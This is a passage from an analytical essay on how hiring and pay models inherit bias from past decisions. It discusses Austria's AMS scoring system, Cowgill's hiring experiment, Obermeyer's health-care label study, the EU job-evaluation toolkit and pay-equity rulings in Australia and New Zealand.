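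In the model, looking after a child or a sick parent lowered a person's predicted chance of employment, and any skill they might gain from it added nothing. The forecast may have been accurate, since some employers avoid hiring mothers and some people with care obligations look for fewer hours. The formula can't separate these causes, so the 0.15 doesn't measure discrimination, nor does it measure what the care is worth.

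The model ranked people but distinguished kinds of work only very crudely. The AMS's notes for explaining scores to jobseekers show that the model divided occupations into production and service jobs. Holl and colleagues' formula adds 0.17 for production jobs. Nurses and programmers would presumably both count as service workers, so the model couldn't rank one occupation above the other. Its education scale was just as coarse, putting a university degree in the same category as a school-leaving certificate.

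Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, a few months before AMS advisers would have had to start using it. The authority objected that the system had no adequate legal basis and amounted to automated decision-making, which European data protection law restricts. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December because it found that advisers made the final decision.

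In December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside. The European Court of Justice had just ruled, in a case about credit scores, that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The lower court therefore had to find out how much the AMS advisers would have depended on the model.

The court ruled again on 1 September 2025, after examining the advisers' role. It found that they had real authority, because they interviewed each person and could correct the score, and the software couldn't overwrite their corrections. It therefore held that the system was lawful. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

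These rulings depended on who made the decision and on what legal basis. They didn't settle whether a public service should lower a woman's score because she looks after someone.

The AMS won too late to revive the project. It had deleted its data and most of its development work in the autumn of 2020, and its head, Johannes Kopf, said that today one would probably use AI instead of those calculations. The social affairs ministry had promised an outside evaluation in its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (BMASGK, 2019), but use of the system never became compulsory. WIFO (2022), an Austrian economic research institute, later reconstructed the three groups for people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, but this can't show what an adviser would have done on seeing the score.

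### A model that chose less conventional candidates

The strongest evidence that a model can depart from the decisions it was trained on comes from a field experiment at a large technology employer. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) followed real applicants for software engineering jobs through interviews and into work, whereas the language-model experiments described earlier used invented applicants.

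The company trained a model on four years of applications for the job, several hundred thousand in all. Each record included the applicant's education, past employers, listed skills and the other words on the CV. The label was whether the applicant had received a job offer. The developers generally left out names and demographic data, and did not try to correct for bias in the company's past choices.

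Over about a year the model scored roughly 40,000 new applicants. It gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer, and the company randomly split this group in half. One half got an interview automatically, and the other went to the company's experienced human screeners as usual. Neither the applicants nor their interviewers knew about the experiment, so a candidate the model had chosen faced the same interview as anyone else.

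The screeners, who did not see the model's scores, approved about half of the people it selected. Another fifth withdrew. The screeners would have rejected the remaining 30%, most often for lack of qualifications, and Cowgill's main results concern this group.

They passed their interviews 37% of the time, and were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the model and the screeners chose. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Cowgill measured productivity by the number of lines of code people added and deleted, a rough measure, although colleagues reviewed every contribution for quality.

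The model also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people with no referral or previous job. These candidates accounted for the gains in productivity.

More surprisingly, the model, which was trained on an engineering company's past decisions, picked candidates with better soft skills than the company's own screeners did. Interviewers rated some of the candidates, and the model's picks scored higher on cultural fit and leadership but no higher on general aptitude. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, another field experiment, similarly suggests that an AI assessment tool detected soft skills and potential that human recruiters had missed.

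Cultural fit and leadership are very different from comforting a patient, and everyone in Cowgill's experiment was applying for technical work. The model ranked people by weighting skills and experience within one occupation, and it didn't compare that occupation with any other.

The experiment also left out a large group of applicants. The company gave extra interviews to people the model selected, but none to people the model had scored below 10% and the screeners had rejected. Some of them might have been excellent engineers. Because the company made an offer to everyone who passed, the model's candidates didn't take anyone's place, whereas an employer with a fixed number of vacancies would have to turn someone else away to hire them.

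### Why inconsistent selectors help

Cowgill explains the result with a simple model of hiring. A recruiter repeatedly has to choose between interviewing a conventional candidate and an unconventional one. The unconventional candidate is more likely to pass the interview, but the recruiter is biased towards the conventional one. The recruiter is also inconsistent, and sometimes picks the unconventional candidate for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a good mood.

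Those lapses work like a small experiment, because they put some unconventional candidates into interviews and the results enter the training data. Suppose that 60% of unconventional candidates pass the interview and 30% of conventional ones do. The table compares the results over 100 pairs of candidates when recruiters are more inconsistent and when they are less so.

| | Recruiters pick the unconventional candidate 40 times | Recruiters pick the unconventional candidate 20 times |
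| --- | --- | --- |
| Offers to unconventional candidates | 24 | 12 |
| Offers to conventional candidates | 18 | 24 |
| Total offers under the recruiters | 42 | 36 |
| Type the model then picks every time | Unconventional | Conventional |
| Total offers under the model | 60 | 30 |

The model picks the type of candidate that received more offers in the past. In the first column, the unconventional candidates' better interviews outweigh the recruiters' bias, so the model reverses the bias. In the second column they don't, and the model makes the bias worse by giving unconventional candidates no chance, where the recruiters gave them one in five.

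With *q* for the share of pairs in which recruiters pick the unconventional candidate, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ for the pass rates of unconventional and conventional candidates, the model corrects the bias when:

*q* × *p*₁ > (1 − *q*) × *p*₀

In this example, *q* must be more than one third. If unconventional candidates passed only 33% of the time, *q* would have to be about 48%, which means recruiters would be choosing almost at random. A model therefore needs much less inconsistency from recruiters to correct large mistakes than small ones.

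If recruiters are perfectly consistent, a model trained on their decisions can't learn to correct their mistakes. If they never interview unconventional candidates, the model will never select those candidates either, and it will match the recruiters' decisions exactly. High agreement with past decisions can therefore be a bad sign. The model at St George's agreed with the selection panel 90–95% of the time. St George's hoped to remove inconsistencies, but on Cowgill's account these were the only thing that might have exposed the panel's mistakes.

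Inconsistency among reviewers is also not enough to correct a bias they share. Cowgill's label was a job offer, which depended on how the candidate did in the interview. If the label had been the recruiter's choice of whom to interview, the model in the first column would have been trained on 60 choices of conventional candidates and 40 of unconventional ones, and would have picked the conventional type every time. The medical models described above predicted reviewers' own decisions, so the reviewers' inconsistency could not have corrected a shared bias in this way. Copying inconsistent reviewers might still improve selection if they were unbiased, because the model would apply their average judgement to everyone.

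Biased interviewers can also undo the correction. If they wrongly failed more than a quarter of the unconventional candidates who should have passed, the 24 offers in the first column would fall below 18 and the model would go back to selecting conventional candidates. If they failed more than half, no amount of inconsistency among recruiters would help. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes the same danger with performance reviews, which pass managers' biases on to any model that uses them to define a good employee. An interviewer who doesn't value empathy will likewise give a candidate no credit for it.

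The theory also assumes that the lapses are random. If recruiters interviewed an unconventional candidate only when they knew something impressive that wasn't on the CV, the model would overestimate other unconventional candidates. Selectors may also be inconsistent about some traits but not others. Cowgill suggests that they may be inconsistent enough for a model to correct a bias about college grades but not one about race or sex.

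Cowgill reports that the gains came from candidates whom screeners had judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. But the 2020 draft doesn't give the figures for this, and its section on the role of noise has a heading but no text. The experiment is good evidence that the model chose better than the screeners, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker.

The theory also implies that a model can give inexperience a negative weight and still help inexperienced applicants, if recruiters counted it against them even more. Amazon's penalty for the word "women's" therefore doesn't show whether women did worse with the tool than they would have with recruiters alone. Franglen used the same comparison in replying to Collier, but it doesn't excuse the school, which was breaking the law.

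The experiment also has some bearing on the Austrian court's confidence in human advisers, because it suggests that people who can overrule a model won't necessarily do so often. Cowgill's screeners agreed with the model's choice of candidates about 60% of the time when they didn't know it, leaving out people who had withdrawn, and 85% of the time when they did. The comparison is limited because agreeing had no downside for the screeners, since those candidates already had an interview, and because the AMS trained its advisers to question the score.

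Once an employer relies on a model to select applicants, the choices become consistent, and the next model learns from them. Unconventional candidates then no longer get accidental opportunities to show their ability, unless the employer deliberately takes some chances, as some newer hiring algorithms are designed to do.

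## Corrections that have been tried, and their results

If developers train a model on the wrong label, it will reproduce that label even if they do everything else carefully. The simplest correction is to choose a different label, and the best-known test of this comes from American health care.

### Changing the label

Health systems use software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used program that predicted each patient's future health-care costs. Hospitals treated the predicted cost as a measure of need. But Black patients had worse access to care, so they cost less than equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost.

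*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the predictions were equally good for both groups, so comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have exposed the problem.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same patients, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They also calculated that removing the disparity altogether would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure often appears beside the other two, but it describes what would happen if equally sick patients were treated alike, which the new label alone did not achieve.

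The program's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health. The new label cut the bias by 86% on one measure, though Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives the figure as 84%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's check mostly removes that concern for this program, but not for others.

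The correction was easy to make because the hospital had already recorded its patients' diagnoses. Developers may not need much data to compare labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to choose between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. The main drawback is that if a programme has a fixed number of places, some patients who would have got one under the old label no longer do.

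A developer who has to keep cost as the label can still choose the inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this remedy for the same kind of program. If people who live far from a hospital go less often but are just as ill, leaving distance out of the model should bring its predictions closer to need. This works only if no other input stands in for distance. In the invented pay formula described earlier, leaving out the share of women made things worse because the weight on caring absorbed the deduction.

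Obermeyer's case concerns patients and applies only partly to work. A doctor can count a patient's illnesses without seeing the bill, though imperfectly, since people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. There is no similar count for the worth of a job. An employer could train a pay model on job-evaluation scores or the public's ratings of social value instead of wages, but would first have to decide that one of these was the right standard.

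The lesson applies more directly to hiring, where an employer can record the outcome it wants. The model in Cowgill's experiment, for example, learned from job offers rather than from which CVs recruiters chose.

### Collecting evidence that the past lacks

A better label doesn't help a program assess the kinds of people an organisation has rarely selected, because the organisation has little data on their outcomes. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested a remedy in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020). Their program scores each applicant on the estimated chance of being hired if interviewed, plus a bonus that grows with the uncertainty of that estimate.

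Suppose an employer has interviewed 400 applicants with a usual background and hired 120 (30%), and interviewed ten with an unusual background and hired two (20%). Without the bonus, a model that only imitates this record will always select applicants with the usual background, so the employer will never learn whether the lower rate was bad luck.

Now let the bonus equal one standard error, a common measure of how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. For a hiring rate *p* among *n* people interviewed, the score is:

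score = *p* + √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The usual applicants get 30% plus 2.3 points, or 32.3%. The unusual applicants get 20% plus 12.6 points, or 32.6%, so the employer interviews ten more of them.

If it hires four of those ten, the record becomes six out of 20. The estimate rises to 30% and the score to 40.2%, so the interviews continue. If it hires none, the estimate falls to 10% and the score to 16.7%. The program then goes back to the usual applicants, having used ten interviews to confirm the first impression.

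Li, Raymond and Bergman applied a more elaborate version to past applications for professional jobs at a large American company. About 10% of the people the company's recruiters chose to interview were Black or Hispanic. The program with the bonus would have more than doubled that share, while models that only imitated the record would have cut it to about 5% or less. Both kinds of model chose applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose, and both chose more women.

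These results come from a simulation. The company had no outcomes for applicants it never interviewed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have done. Cowgill's field experiment provides firmer evidence on this point because the company in that study interviewed the people its model chose.

Both programs learn only which applicants the company will hire, and this limit matters more for the worth of skills. If interviewers give no credit for empathy, more interviews with empathetic people will only confirm that the company doesn't hire them.

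To learn what a kind of work is worth, an organisation would have to experiment with the work itself. A hospital could add nursing hours on randomly chosen wards and compare deaths, complications and complaints with those on other wards. This would cost far more than ten interviews, but it would produce evidence that pay records don't contain.

### Fixing the weights in advance

Job evaluation lets an employer choose openly how much weight to give each skill, whereas a model would take the weights from past pay. The European Commission and the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), an EU agency, published *EU-wide guidelines on gender-neutral job evaluation and classification systems* (2026), a voluntary toolkit to support the EU's Pay Transparency Directive.

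In the toolkit's full method, a committee reads a profile of each job and gives it a level on each of 14 scales, most of which run from 0 to 5. Members first choose levels privately, then meet to agree on a level for each scale. Each scale has a maximum number of points, and the maximums add up to 1,200.

| Factor | Share of points | Scales and their maximum points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skills | 40% | Knowledge 144, communication 96, problem-solving 96, planning 72, physical skills 72 |
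| Responsibility | 35% | People 144, information 96, money 96, goods and equipment 84 |
| Effort | 15% | Emotional 72, mental 60, physical 48 |
| Working conditions | 10% | Physical and psychological environment 84, organisational environment 36 |

Emotional effort counts for more than physical effort, and responsibility for people counts for as much as knowledge. On the emotional scale, level 2 means occasionally dealing with upset people, level 4 frequent exposure to emotionally charged situations, and level 5 constant exposure to great distress. New York's old pay formula, by contrast, gave no weight to contact with difficult clients.

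Suppose two invented jobs differ on only five of the scales, and points rise evenly with level (knowledge goes up to level 8).

| Scale | Care job | Technical job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | level 4, 72 points | level 5, 90 points |
| Problem-solving | level 3, 57.6 points | level 4, 76.8 points |
| Responsibility for people | level 4, 115.2 points | level 1, 28.8 points |
| Goods and equipment | level 2, 33.6 points | level 4, 67.2 points |
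| Emotional effort | level 4, 57.6 points | level 1, 14.4 points |
| Total | 336 points | 277.2 points |

The care job scores well above the technical job, but its lead depends heavily on its level for responsibility for people. That scale covers both looking after people and managing staff. Level 4 includes providing care and making decisions that affect people's welfare. Level 2 covers work that adds to others' safety and comfort with little authority to make decisions. A committee could plausibly put a care assistant at either level. At level 2, the care job would score 278.4 points, almost the same as the technical job. If the committee also lowered the care job's emotional effort to level 2, it would score 249.6 and fall behind.

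Fair weights don't guarantee a fair result. The European Commission and EIGE warn of this and list typical mistakes, such as treating the ability to calm an upset patient as a natural talent, or valuing a conversation with a senior manager above one with a patient. They also warn against counting the same skill twice. In one of their examples, a logistics company has a scale for technical innovation, which suits its mostly male IT staff. It adds another for constantly adapting procedures, which its mostly female coordinators do whenever staff or schedules change.

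Employers may change the weights if they have a strong, objective and gender-neutral reason. The Commission and EIGE recommend their own weights as a default in one place and describe them as purely illustrative and not endorsed in another. Employers can therefore adapt the scheme to their work, but an employer could also decide that technical skill is unusually important and restore something close to the old ranking.

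Even an agreed score doesn't determine the wage. Under the toolkit's simpler method for small organisations, an employer might turn a ranking into pay by setting the middle of the lowest grade at €1,800 a month and adding 15% for each grade above it. The middle of the fourth grade would then be €2,738, or €3,110 with steps of 20%. The employer chooses the step partly according to its budget, so job evaluation can put a carer and a technician in the right order without showing how far apart their pay should be.

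In their toolkit, the Commission and EIGE advise employers not to base new pay ranges on existing salaries, which may reflect past bias, and not to rely on market data alone. They also advise raising the pay of undervalued jobs instead of cutting anyone else's, so a correction will usually increase the wage bill. The toolkit is too new for anyone to know whether pay for care work rises after employers adopt it, and its case studies describe fictitious organisations.

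Few countries have put the directive fully into law. By 18 September 2026, more than three months after the deadline, only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had done so, according to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026). Belgium, Estonia and Poland had adopted parts of it, 13 countries were working on drafts, and six, including Germany and Austria, had published nothing. AusztriaHirek.hu's *Ausztria késik a bérátláthatósági irányelvvel* (2026) reports that still only five countries had fully adopted the directive in early November, and that Austria could face a fine of at least €2.459 million.

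Littler's *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026) reports that Spain followed with a royal decree-law that came into force on 19 November. The lower house of parliament must approve such decrees for them to stay in force. The Irish Times' *Employers increasingly wary of changes to come under pay transparency rules* (2026) reports that only a fifth of employers surveyed for an Irish law firm thought they had made significant progress on the outstanding issues.

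Under one of the directive's rules, employers may no longer ask applicants what they earned before, according to Euractiv. This could reduce the influence of past pay on new wages without any job evaluation, giving workers who leave underpaid jobs a better chance of earning more. But the rule will do little for someone who moves from one nursery to another if both pay the usual rate.

### Adjusting the model

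An employer might want a language model to read the job profiles and assign the levels, to save the committee time. The model could then restore the old ranking by giving care jobs low levels. Researchers have tried to correct similar problems, but so far mostly in how models treat individual people.

The easiest correction is to ask the model to be fair. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven models 120 real CVs with different names or pronouns. The models had to rate each candidate, decide whether to hire them and propose a salary. In some runs, the researchers added a sentence about the company's commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion, asked for reasons, or did both.

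Without these additions, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but most offered women less money. Neither addition reduced these differences consistently, even for salaries, where they worked best. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

This result is hard to interpret because Gerszberg and colleagues scored bias as one minus the *p*-value. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large if the model treated both groups alike. For a perfectly fair model, *p*-values would be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so the score would average about 0.5 and vary by chance from one prompt to the next. For a clearly biased model, the score would be close to 1 whether the pay gap was large or small, so a prompt could halve the gap and hardly change the score. The models, which include GPT-3.5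 and LLaMA 2, are also old, and the work comes from a 2024 master's thesis.

A model whose answers pass a test may still associate people's backgrounds with ability. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such associations inside three small open models. They gave each model sentences from experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and from novices, and recorded the numbers the model computed while producing its answer. They averaged these numbers for each group and used the difference between the two averages as a direction representing expertise. They could then measure how far along this direction the model placed any user.

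To check that this direction affected the models' behaviour, the researchers pushed the models along it. The models wrote more complex answers when pushed towards expertise and simpler ones when pushed away from it. In a separate task, the smallest model recommended hiring 49.6% of applicants for an IT job without a push, 74.6% when pushed towards expertise, and 24.8% when pushed away from it.

Fuentes and Mueller then had users mention their sex, race or income in questions about work. The expertise score shifted with these details more than the complexity of the answers did. One model gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users, so the pattern wasn't a simple copy of familiar prejudice. Fuentes and Mueller reported no significant differences by sex or race in their main comparison, so the evidence of hidden associations is stronger for income and for particular occupations.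 Income also affected the answers, so an ordinary test could have caught that effect.

An association that never affects a model's answers does no harm, but one that doesn't affect answers on one task might affect them on another. The hiring experiment shows that the same direction can influence more than one task. It also suggests correcting the model by changing its internal numbers directly. Karvonen and Marks reported in 2025 that removing the directions for race and sex kept differences in models' hiring decisions below 2.5 percentage points, even in realistic settings where instructions to be fair had failed.

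That is a good result for applicants, but it probably wouldn't change the ranking of jobs much. A model that no longer links "nanny" with women may still have learned from thousands of advertisements that nannies earn little. To test whether prompts can correct that, researchers could give a model the EU's level descriptions and a set of job profiles without titles, then compare its levels with those of a trained committee. The important cases would be the ones where the committee rated a care job above a better-paid technical job.

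### Changing the pay itself

Correcting a model does not change existing wages. Some governments have changed the wages themselves, which also changes the data that later models learn from. Medicare, for example, has made small cuts to the value of procedures, and Australia has made much larger changes.

Australia's industrial tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, sets minimum pay for whole industries. Since 2022 the law has required it to assess the value of work without assumptions based on gender, and to consider whether such assumptions have kept pay down. In its case on aged care, the Commission heard evidence about skills that job descriptions often omit, such as reading the mood of a resident with dementia. It found that carers' qualifications had been compared with those of metalworkers in past decisions, and that these skills had never been properly valued.

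The Commission gave aged care staff who provide direct care a 15% rise from June 2023. In March 2024 it decided on further increases, bringing the total to up to 28.5%. In April 2025 it found undervaluation in five more sets of minimum wages, including those for childcare workers and pharmacists. Pharmacists got 14.1% over three years, and the Commission proposed larger rises for some other groups. Taxpayers largely funded the aged care increases. The federal government set aside 11.3 billion Australian dollars over four years for the first 15% alone.

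These decisions raised pay quickly and did not depend on the public or employers changing their minds. A model trained on several years of pay records would lag behind the new rates, as the invented employer's model did. Researchers could test a language model for the same lag by asking it what an Australian aged-care worker should earn and comparing the answer with the old minimum.

A government can easily undo such a correction, as New Zealand's did. After a care worker, Kristine Bartlett, brought a court case, the government agreed in 2017 to raise the pay of about 55,000 care and support workers by between 15% and 50%. A 2020 law made it easier for other mostly female occupations to bring claims. In May 2025 the government rushed through a law that cancelled 33 claims already under way. To qualify for a claim, an occupation must now have been at least 70% female for ten years, up from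 the old threshold of 60%, and the law restricts which jobs a claim can use for comparison.

Ministers argued that claims compared very different jobs and so had moved away from the issue of sex discrimination. They also expected to save 12.8 billion New Zealand dollars over four years. Parliament did not re-evaluate the cancelled claimants' work before it acted, so the reversal is no evidence that those workers were fairly paid. It does show that where the state pays for care, a government may refuse to fund the higher wages that would follow from a finding of undervaluation.

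### Who should set the weights

An earlier American dispute raised the question of who has the right to decide what work is worth. In 1983 a judge ordered Washington State to give back pay and higher wages to more than 15,000 employees, most of them women, after consultants scored the state's jobs. The consultants gave registered nurses 573 points and computer systems analysts 426, although analysts earned 56% more on the market. Laundry workers and truck drivers both got 97 points, but the drivers earned 41% more. An appeal court overturned the ruling in 1985, and the state then settled with the union.

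Peter Germanis attacked the original ruling in *Comparable Worth, Part 2* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that campaigns for free markets. He argued that no objective scale of value exists, so evaluators merely replace the judgements of millions of buyers and workers with their own. His best evidence is that a second consulting firm's system would have found no disparity between comparable male and female jobs in Washington. The first system used four factors and a committee, while the second used 45 factors and a computer.

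This is strong evidence that the method can determine the result, but it doesn't show that both methods were equally good. If the second firm took its weights from existing pay, as policy-capturing schemes do, it would have found less to correct.

Germanis also argued that wages carry information that points leave out. A hospital that can't find nurses at the current wage has to offer more, whatever the job's point score. If evaluators set a wage too high, too many people apply and employers hire fewer workers, perhaps replacing some with machines. The least skilled women would lose their jobs first. Better pay in traditionally female jobs might also slow women's movement into law or engineering, and each occupation would have a reason to lobby for more points.

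Later pay figures give the market view some support. By May 2025 American nurses earned almost as much as network administrators, whose job is related to that of systems analysts but not the same. Nurses' pay seems to have moved much closer to computing pay since 1983 without a national law on comparable worth, though nurses' training has also changed. Childcare pay has not caught up in the same way, which on the market view could simply mean that parents can't or won't pay more.

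The prediction of job losses depends on employers having to compete for staff. Evidence reported by Ehrenberg and Smith suggests that hospitals often don't, and in that case a higher minimum wage can attract more nurses without making them unprofitable to employ. Australia could test both predictions by comparing vacancies, staffing and the number of care places before and after the rises. If Germanis is right, applications should increase while employers cut jobs.

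Leaving pay to the market is hardest where a government buys most of the care. The wage of a worker in a publicly funded care home depends on what the government will pay the home, so officials already judge the worth of the work whenever they set the budget. The choice is whether somebody explains that judgement. A tribunal can hear evidence and give reasons, but Parliament has to raise the taxes. That gives Parliament a better claim to the final decision, but also a stronger temptation to keep carers' pay low.

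A committee of managers and staff is better placed to know what a job involves, but, like a comparable-worth law, it can compare only jobs within one organisation. Surveys would give the public a say, but the results would depend on whether the questions were about prestige or social value.

Software developers have the weakest claim to decide what nursing is worth, since nobody chose them to do it. Yet a developer who trains a pay model on wages has chosen a set of weights, which the employer who buys the model may never see. The developer could at least publish the model's estimates for a standard list of paired jobs, so that a care workers' union could see how it ranks them and challenge the result.
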